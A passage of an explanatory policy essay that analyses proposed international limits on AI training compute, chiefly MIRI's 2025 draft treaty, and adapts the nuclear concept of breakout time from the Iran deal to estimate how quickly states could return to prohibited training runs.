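# Breakout time and reversibility in agreements that limit AI compute

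## What a compute limit restricts

In proposed international agreements, a compute limit caps the chips or computation a party may use to develop artificial intelligence. "Compute" covers both the chips and the calculations they perform to train and run AI models. No such agreement is in force. The existing drafts come from researchers who fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control.

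Suppose a state complies with such an agreement by switching off a data centre that holds 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training there stops immediately, but the chips stay installed and connected, and the staff still know how to run the data centre. Whether the state has given up anything lasting depends on whether the agreement limits the computation in a single training run, the hardware in a single cluster, or the state's total stock of chips.

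*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training runs and clusters but not the total stock of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, published it as a draft in November 2025. It takes the form of a treaty between the United States and China, open to other states, with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses that need further study.

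### Training, inference and the units

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training is the computation that adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. Pre-training builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. Post-training then refines how the model does particular tasks, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and doesn't change the parameters. The same chips can do both training and inference, which causes much of the difficulty in drafting a limit.

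A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, such as 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Dividing the total by the speed gives the time the run will take. Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, so a count of operations needs a rule for different number formats. Under the MIRI draft, the total is the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink it by switching to a format with fewer digits.

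The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the speed of one Nvidia H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit does not account for memory, which also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take to perform 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP of training. The chips have a combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in 8-bit. Real training runs lose time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes the chips achieve half the 8-bit speed, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 takes two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

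### Three limits, and how each one leaks

A limit on training runs restricts an activity. The state with the dark data centre complies with it, and so does a state that uses all its chips for inference and buys more every month, because neither has trained anything. Both own the parts for a cluster as large as their chip stock allows. If the agreement also limits clusters, technicians can break that rule by connecting racks. The 10,000 chips in the example could then reach the run limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours of running time, on the same assumptions as before.

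A limit on cluster size restricts how chips are arranged, not how many a party owns. If a party spread the same 10,000 chips over 625 sites, sixteen to a site, with no fast connection between them, no cluster would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but the party could still truck the chips back together. The draft forbids splitting clusters to escape the rule, though its wording on chips that sit together or in storage raises other difficulties. Even if the chips stayed apart, one site of sixteen, working alone, could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, the level above which the draft prohibits post-training. A patient group could therefore break the post-training limit on hardware that nobody monitors. This would violate the agreement, since the draft bars the use of small clusters for prohibited training, but the cluster limit would not prevent it.

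The remaining option is to limit the total stock of chips. Under a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents per state, a state that holds all 10,000 in one hall complies fully, yet it could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. For a stock cap alone to stretch that run to two years, it would have to be sixteen chips for the whole country, and no state would sign that. A stock cap does more against larger runs, since 10^26 FLOP would occupy the same hall for almost four months. Its value therefore depends heavily on how large a run the parties fear.

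Actual stocks are far above any of these figures. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that a US House committee found Washington had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips are not necessarily delivered, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November describing a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. Even a small fraction of the approved chips would fill the hall in the example several times over.

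Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing chips so that people could continue using today's models. They acknowledge that a state that violated the agreement might then reach a dangerous system before anyone could intervene. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They are counting on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement to compensate for the shorter breakout time. This assumption is the main weakness of the draft, or at least the part that most needs evidence.

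### The draft's numbers and the case for counting compute

| Limit in the MIRI draft | What applies above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | Developers must report the run in advance and obtain approval | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP in a post-training run | Prohibition | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP in any training run | Prohibition | 2 years |
| 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility | Not applicable |

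Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 FLOP and the prohibited levels, a developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and supervised runs for some of these uses could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

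The cluster limit of sixteen H100s is meant to avoid affecting ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. No one defends the figure as exact. According to a note in the version of the text at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sixteen is double the number the book gave as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might have to be lowered to eight.

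Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a rule that applies only once the dangerous model exists comes too late. Total FLOP, the number of operations used in training, is easier to define, and a developer can estimate it in advance. It has also tracked capability fairly well, since the growth of training compute has been the main source of progress in recent years. Large amounts of compute are also hard to get without anyone noticing, because AI chips, unlike software, pass through a supply bottleneck. Most come from one designer (Nvidia) and one manufacturer (TSMC, in Taiwan), which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

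The prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP is a little below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. The lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall released parameters, but it can try to prevent people from substantially improving these models with further training. The draft therefore classes any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP.

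Fixed compute limits stop working as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3 falls from 3 × 10^24 to 10^24 operations in a year. More than a year has passed since the draft appeared, so a run at the top of the permitted range may already produce a model as good as DeepSeek-V3, which the draft used to mark the frontier. The size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks by the same factor.

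The draft addresses this in two ways. It would restrict research into better training methods, a measure it describes as regrettable and which is much more intrusive than counting chips. It would also let the agreement's technical body change the thresholds as methods improve. In an urgent case, the head of that body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could block a lasting reduction in the thresholds.

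The definitions also leave a smaller gap. The draft caps each run, but its articles on definitions and training give no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer might therefore build a model in instalments that each stay under the cap. The gap is probably manageable, because inspectors would see any instalment above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse it, though the decision would be left to their judgement.

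Training limits also do little to restrict inference. Scher and colleagues note early signs that models become more capable by using more computation on each answer, which a cap on training FLOP does not limit. They accept that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, the parties would have to control its use as well as the training of its successors.

### Domestic law and the state of diplomacy

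Domestic law can use compute thresholds to assign duties rather than to limit training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses training compute to help decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties, such as testing and reporting. A developer that crosses the threshold may still train the model and keep all its chips. China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Regulators can then inspect training data and algorithms. Rules like these may make developers more careful, but a country could enforce them fully without losing any capacity to train models.

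Export controls reduce the computing capacity available to other countries, but not that of the country imposing them. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that covers certain overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Losing all overseas compute could lengthen the gap between major releases at the Chinese developer Moonshot from about six months to more than a year, according to an unnamed person familiar with its operations cited in a VOA article. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that limits on access have real effects. However, the rule is unilateral, so the US can loosen it at any time, and the chips remain in their data centres for other customers.

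The United States and China have so far mostly agreed to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI, TAG24 reported at the time in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Their September summit in Washington produced a formal announcement of that dialogue and of a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes near-identical wording from both sides. The mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026).

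The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. It concerns how armed forces use AI and has no bearing on how much compute anyone may own.

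As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits compute, and neither government has publicly proposed one in these talks. Trump said during the Shenzhen trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. MIRI's plan for reaching its proposed agreement puts secure channels between senior officials in the second stage and negotiations over training limits in the third. The incident channel would belong to the second stage, once it works. Trump and Xi are due to meet again within days, for the fourth time this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

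## What breakout time and reversibility mean

Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to break a limit until it achieves a specified prohibited result. For the state with the dark data centre, part of that time is the roughly 28 hours of computing it would need to finish a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. Cold War analysts used "breakout" to describe their worry that a superpower might suddenly abandon a treaty's limits, for instance on missile defences. In the later dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, analysts estimated breakout time in months.

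### How analysts calculated it for Iran

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Iran raised the share with gas centrifuges, machines that spin a uranium gas at high speed. Its breakout time was the time it would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), this time depends on the capacity of the centrifuges and on the size and enrichment of the stock fed into them.

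Estimating breakout time also requires a threshold for how much material is enough to make a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sets a "significant quantity" at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, worked through the arithmetic shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect both the amount of material and how far the centrifuges enrich it. Going from natural uranium to one significant quantity takes about 5,000 units. Iran had about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges running, and each could do about one unit of work a year:

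5,000 units ÷ 9,000 units a year ≈ 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

Iran also held tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. Using that instead of natural uranium would have cut the time to three months, and also switching on another 9,000 idle centrifuges would have cut it to between four and six weeks. A partly enriched stock saves so much time because most of the work comes early. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Better centrifuges shorten the time too. The later IR-2m does three to five units a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

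Even with all this physics, analysts could only estimate breakout time as a range, because they had to guess how quickly Iran could rearrange its centrifuges, how many would break and how much uranium it would waste. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put Iran's breakout time in February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

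### What the 2015 deal changed

The deal was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, for at least ten years. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published in April 2015, listed the cuts behind that figure. Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, with only 5,060 enriching uranium, and its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. By Heinonen's figures, 5,060 old centrifuges need just under a year to do 5,000 units of work, so the official estimate is at least plausible. According to the Arms Control Association (2021), US intelligence agencies also estimated about a year in January 2019, when Iran was still complying.

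The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. By May 2025, shortly before US and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week.

### Four specifications for AI

Iran's breakout time had a definite meaning because analysts mostly agreed on what to count. A breakout time for AI must specify the prohibited result, the stock a party starts with, when the clock starts, and whether the party prepares openly or in secret. To see how much each of these matters, suppose the state with 10,000 H100s in the earlier example needs three weeks to reconnect the machines and prepare its software. The three weeks are invented, and the computing times rest on the same assumptions as before.

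| Change to the example | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None: a run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips, open preparation, clock starting at the decision | 22 days |
| The prohibited result is a run of 10^26 FLOP | 138 days |
| The state starts with 1,000 chips | 33 days |
| The clock starts when the training run starts | 28 hours |
| Secrecy doubles the preparation time | 43 days |

The choice of result mattered just as much for Iran. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* calculated that the same 6,104 centrifuges would need at least 2.3 months to make fuel for one bomb but at least 3.5 years for five, since the enriched stock would soon run out. Producing a finished bomb also takes longer than producing only its fuel. Aaj TV's *US intelligence* reported that, before the strikes of June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran needed three to six months to produce the uranium and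 build a bomb. The uranium alone would have taken about a week. Likewise, a party that completes an AI training run of 10^24 FLOP may still need a good deal of testing and post-training to get a model that can do serious harm.

The starting stock includes trained models as well as chips. A state that already holds a strong model could skip pre-training and start a prohibited post-training run. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes under three hours of computing in the same hall.

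It makes sense to define breakout time as starting at the decision to break out, but outsiders rarely learn of such a decision when a government makes it. The IAEA avoids this problem by assuming that the necessary facilities already exist and that the state has tested its processes and built the non-nuclear parts. On those assumptions, it estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days. A cautious AI agreement would similarly assume that the cables, code and training data are ready.

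Secrecy makes the breakout time longer in the example, but it may give the other parties less warning. If they notice nothing until training starts, they have 28 hours instead of 22 days. The one-year figure for Iran assumed that Iran would use its declared sites, so it did not cover a secret breakout. The Congressional Research Service points out that the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert sites. Heinonen also described a "creep-out", in which a state exceeds a limit little by little, so the breakout has no clear start. A party that kept a few more spare chips each month than the agreement allowed would be doing the same.

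### Other times that people confuse with it

The training run is only the last part of breakout time. In the example, it takes 28 hours out of 22 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP takes up most of the total.

Detection time runs from the violation until the other parties know about it, and response time runs from then until their response takes effect. Breakout time has to be longer than the two combined. If the other parties in the example need 15 days for their response to take effect, they must detect the violation within seven days, and those seven days are the response window. The IAEA now uses "detection time" for the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, which is closer to what "response window" means here. Heinonen thought inspectors would notice an open Iranian violation within two weeks at worst. If Iran hid its work, collecting and analysing environmental samples would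 take about three months, leaving only three or four months to act.

Catch-up time is how long a party that advances secretly needs to match the capability of a rival that has stopped. Because it is measured against a rival rather than a fixed result, a country could catch up without crossing any compute threshold, or cross one and still be behind. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives an illustrative scenario in which a country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up because it can no longer learn from the leader's advances.

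Nuclear scholars also use the term "latency" for a country's underlying capacity to build a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as technology. A country with more latency will usually have a shorter breakout time, though latency itself is not a measure of time.

### Reversibility

Reversibility is how quickly a party can undo a limit it has carried out, and how little it loses by doing so. Some limits are slow to reverse even though the party loses little. For example, a state that cancels an order for new chips can order them again at the same price, but it goes to the back of the queue and may wait a year. Other limits are fast to reverse but disruptive. If a state promises to use its chips only for inference, and hospitals and banks come to depend on them, it could switch the chips to training within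 days, but it would have to cut those customers off.

A limit that is hard to reverse does not guarantee a long breakout time. A state that destroys half of its 20,000 H100s must buy new chips to replace them, but the remaining 10,000 can complete the 10^24 run in 28 hours. Something similar seems to have happened in Iran. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) reported that, after two months of war, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need roughly one year to complete a weapon. Much of Iran's highly enriched uranium had survived, and that stock largely determined how long a weapon would take.

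Some changes can't be reversed. US officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had returned to the deal's limits after breaching them, its breakout time would still have been under a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. An AI agreement faces the same problem with training methods. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are. He works at MIRI and uses its draft agreement as his model. He rates a state's refusal of inspections as reversible, but continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

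### The argument for carrying the idea over

*AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the Iran deal as a direct model for a pause in AI development. Its author would set the limits so that a rogue developer needed two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Reasoning of this kind depends on four premises:

1. The prohibited result requires a physical input that is hard to obtain.
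2. Inspectors can establish how much of that input a party has and how fast it can use it.
3. The parties know how much of it the prohibited result takes, and the amount stays roughly the same.
4. The time this leaves is long enough for others to detect a violation and act.

If all four hold, negotiators can choose a breakout time and work back to the limits, much as they did in 2015.

The premise about a scarce input is the strongest. Large training runs need advanced chips, and *AI Breakout Time* argues that these chips are easier to control at the source than centrifuges. Centrifuge parts generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and only Carl Zeiss makes their optics. ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year and they cost $200 million to $400 million each, so a buyer can't easily hide purchases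 of them.

AI compute is harder to count than enriched uranium, even though chips come in whole units with a published speed and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors can't find hidden ones with a radiation detector. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level, but they can't tell afterwards what a chip has been doing, because computation leaves no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

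Whether enough time remains depends partly on how quickly institutions act. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) warns that treaties may be too slow for AI because models spread easily once someone releases them. Uranium can't be copied this way. The warning is a good reason to act before a dangerous model exists, but it applies less to a breakout that still requires months of training on thousands of chips.

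### No fixed significant quantity

The nuclear analogy is weakest in assuming a known and stable amount, because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The nuclear threshold is also approximate. The Washington Institute notes that a weapon can need somewhat less than 25 kilograms if the designer compresses the uranium with large amounts of explosive. But the physics of uranium does not change from year to year.

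*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure this progress: how much less compute a fixed capability needs, and how much more capability a fixed amount of compute provides. For an agreement, the first shows how fast the parties must lower a threshold, and the second shows how much stronger permitted models become if they don't. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Sixteen H100s need two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. After a year of progress, they could train an equally good model in eight months at the low estimate, or in 12 days at the high estimate. A nuclear inspector would face the same problem if the significant quantity fell in a year from 25 kilograms to eight at the low estimate, or to less than half a kilogram at the high estimate.

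The negotiators of the Iran deal also had to account for technical progress. Breakout time is the work required divided by the rate of work, so a centrifuge three times as fast shortens it as much as an algorithm that needs a third of the compute. Heinonen thought research on advanced centrifuges, perhaps ten to twenty times as efficient as the old ones, was the most important threat to a one-year breakout time, and the deal restricted that research. But he expected Iran to need at least three years to get such machines working on a semi-industrial scale. AI developers can use a better training method in their next run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, because it needs no new machines.

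Some evidence suggests that small training runs benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over a decade for large runs (about 2.3 times per year), where earlier work had found 22,000 times (about 2.7 per year). For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20 times (about 1.35 per year). This finding offers limited reassurance because the "small" runs that an AI agreement permits are much larger. A run of 10^22 FLOP is a million times larger than the tiny runs in the estimate.

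Limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on the compute available for experiments. The paper adopts this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, but acknowledges that it fails if AI systems can speed up research without more compute. This could happen under an agreement that lets capable models keep running inference.

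The remaining reply is to make the threshold adjustable, as the MIRI draft does. *AI Breakout Time* also proposes this, and raises the possibility of destroying the strongest permitted models if someone leaked a better training method. Lowering the threshold can't work forever, though. *Is a Pause Enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run too small for governments to police. On this view, an adjustable threshold delays the policy's failure, but the length of the delay depends on the rate of progress, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

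### Can anyone predict the dangerous point?

Even a perfect count of chips would not show when a model becomes dangerous. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that nuclear inspectors can schedule visits by a state's breakout time, but that AI has no mature science for predicting how capabilities improve, and new ones can appear unexpectedly. *AI Breakout Time* adds that AI progress speeds up because better models help build their successors, whereas each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work as the last. This overstates the contrast, because enrichment also goes fastest near the end, since most of the work goes into reaching 20 percent. The real difference is that physicists know in advance how enrichment will speed up, but nobody knows this about AI progress.

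The essay's author responds by allowing a wide margin, aiming for three years in the hope of getting at least one. But the author thinks AI that can improve itself without human help may be only one or two years away at current rates, so a breakout time of two to three years would mean destroying some of today's best models or sharply cutting the supply of chips.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse write that many experts think compute is still the easiest part of AI to govern, because it can be traced and counted and few firms make it. They suggest building controls into the chips, which they consider feasible because AI chips are general-purpose computing devices. These controls could block a chip from joining a training run above an agreed size. If the controls worked, inspectors would have less need to predict how long a breakout takes, but someone would still have to choose the size limit.

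In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the comparison on more modest grounds. Critics point to many differences, including AI's many civilian uses and its fast, uncertain development, but Hatz argues that nuclear concepts can help people think precisely about AI even where nuclear policies would fail. Breakout time seems to be one such concept. If negotiators know which chips a party has, they can calculate how long it needs to complete 10^24 FLOP about as well as Heinonen could calculate the time to 25 kilograms. They can't yet calculate how long it needs to build a dangerous model, so a treaty that guaranteed "one year of breakout time" without specifying which of the two it meant would give its parties little assurance.

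## How long each route back to prohibited compute takes

For a training run of a stated size, breakout time is a sum of three parts:

breakout time = time to obtain chips + time to install and connect them + training time

A state that switches off a data centre but leaves the chips in place skips the first part and most of the second. A state that destroys its chips faces all three. Training time comes from a simple division:

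training time = C ÷ (N × p × u)

Here C is the total FLOP in the run, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve.

### Training time

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the peak speed of an H100 at 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and assumes that chips achieve 40 percent of their peak. A thousand H100s then perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^24 operations. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

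| Size of run | Chips | Training time | Time for an equally good model after a tenfold gain in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | About 5 years | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 500,000 | 58 days | 5.8 days |

Scher and colleagues estimated two years rather than five for 16 chips because they assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which gets 2.5 times as much work out of each chip. For the same reason, the 28 hours given earlier for 10,000 chips become 69 hours here. A developer that can train well in 8-bit arithmetic will get the shorter time, so inspectors who want a safety margin should plan for that time. All the training times below use Dean's slower figure.

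A cluster of 500,000 H100s is no longer unusual. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a public database, built from satellite images and permits, of the largest American AI data centres. The 13 sites it covered at launch accounted for about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025. Epoch AI expected one of them, xAI's Colossus 2, to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that size it could complete 10^27 FLOP in three weeks.

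The formula's least certain number is u, which depends partly on the network between the chips. Nvidia (2024) reported that its network equipment sustained 95 percent of the possible data traffic at the first Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips, and that standard equipment would manage 60 percent. If u fell in the same proportion, the 58-day run would take about 92 days. That is close to the worst case, because chips also do work that doesn't involve the network and Nvidia was advertising a product. A party that has to use poor cables and switches would probably lose weeks rather than years on a large run.

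### What better algorithms change

At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes from about seven months to a little over two years. The gain shortens only the training time. Suppose a party needs four months to install 500,000 chips and 58 days to train on them, or 180 days in total. A tenfold gain cuts the training to six days, but the total falls only to 128 days.

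The party could instead use the gain to train with fewer chips, which may help it more. Dean estimates that a data centre needed about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2023 and forecasts 0.7 kilowatts for 2026 hardware. At those rates, the 500,000 chips need 350 to 650 megawatts, comparable to the output of a power station. After the gain, 50,000 chips can train an equally good model in the same 58 days on 35 to 65 megawatts. A site of that size is harder to notice and quicker to build, so better algorithms can also shorten the installation.

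### Steps that overlap, and steps that break no rule

The three parts add up exactly only if a party finishes each one before starting the next, and builders rarely work that way. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* gives xAI's own account of the first Colossus: about 122 days for the first 100,000 chips and roughly 92 more to double the number. Suppose a party with the same schedule wants a run of 10^27 FLOP. If it waits for all 200,000 chips, it starts training on day 214 and finishes on day 359. If it starts with the first 100,000 on day 122 and adds the rest as soon as they are ready, it finishes on day 313. (This assumes that adding chips to the run costs no time.)

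A party can also do much of the work before it violates anything. Under a limit on training runs alone, it may build halls, connect them to the grid, buy network switches, collect data and write training code. Nvidia says that the Colossus facility and supercomputer took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. If construction finished on the day training began, 103 days passed before any chips arrived. Another party could do that 103 days of work openly by describing the building as an inference centre.

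Even the start of training may not reveal much. If the only rule is a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run on 1,000 chips stays legal until its last moments on day 29. The MIRI draft's approval rule helps because the same 1,000 chips pass 10^22 FLOP in seven hours, after which the operator can no longer claim the run is small. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before a party moves AI chips, so filling a hall with them without notice would be a violation some time before training began.

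### Switching a running cluster

The fastest route is to switch a cluster from permitted work to a prohibited training run. The operator stops the permitted work, loads the training software and data, and starts the run. Operators don't seem to publish how long this takes. The nearest evidence is Nvidia's figure of 19 days for Colossus, which included bringing in the racks and connecting them. Switching a cluster already wired for training should take less time, and a few days seems plausible for staff who have practised.

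The 19 days are not a strict upper limit. Nvidia does not give the number of chips in use when training began, so the first run may have started on a small part of the cluster. A cluster designed for inference may also lack the connections between chips that large training runs need, and the operator would then have to do some rewiring first.

With 10,000 running H100s, a party whose switch took the full 19 days would complete 10^24 FLOP about 22 days after its decision. If the switch took three days, the party would finish within a week. Little would change outside the building, because the cluster would use the same cooling equipment and power line as before. The best external sign might be complaints from customers who lost service, but an operator with spare capacity could avoid these complaints.

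### Powering up an idle site

The state with the dark data centre has a little more to do, because its technicians must restore the power, start the cooling, test the machines and replace whatever has failed. Again there appear to be no published times, but two figures help to set a range. Colossus went from first rack to first training in 19 days, with heavier physical work. When it has no better information, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, all of which is already complete at an idle site. The three weeks in the earlier example were invented, but they look about right for 10,000 chips and may be too long.

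This holds only if the site keeps its electricity supply. Ten thousand H100s need about 13 megawatts by Dean's 2023 figure, and a utility might not reserve that much for a customer that isn't using it. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports an average wait of four years for power in the United States, based on a study by the property firm JLL. That average is for developers who go through the normal process. A government that had decided to break an agreement could take the electricity from other users or bring in generators. But for a private company that had decided to do the same, losing the connection would probably matter more than losing anything else on the site.

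Prohibited computing is easier to detect at a site that had been idle than at one already running, because a previously unused building starts to draw power and give off heat. The MIRI draft lists thermal imaging among the methods states may use to check on each other. Satellite images may come too late, however, because ten thousand chips can finish the prohibited run in about three days. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution images of a site are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, and high-resolution ones only sporadically.

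### Installing stored chips

A party with a warehouse full of chips doesn't need time to obtain them, but it still needs time to build somewhere to house them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that companies usually take delivery of chips at the end of construction. A party with stored chips therefore faces much the same building work as a company waiting for an order.

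Published construction times vary widely, partly because each source starts counting at a different point. Epoch AI counts from the first visible work on the land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They count from project approval until the chips are running, which excludes earlier planning. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

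| Project | What the period covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Conversion of an existing building | 122 days | Nvidia |
| Colossus 2, first 200 megawatts | Development | 6 months | Bisnow |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, first 147 megawatts | Up to the connection of power | 13 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI | Development | About 15 months | Bisnow |
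| Typical major project in the United Arab Emirates | Approval to running chips | 22 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same in the United States | Approval to running chips | 24 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same in Germany | Approval to running chips | 42 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| American sites in Epoch AI's database | Start of construction to one gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |

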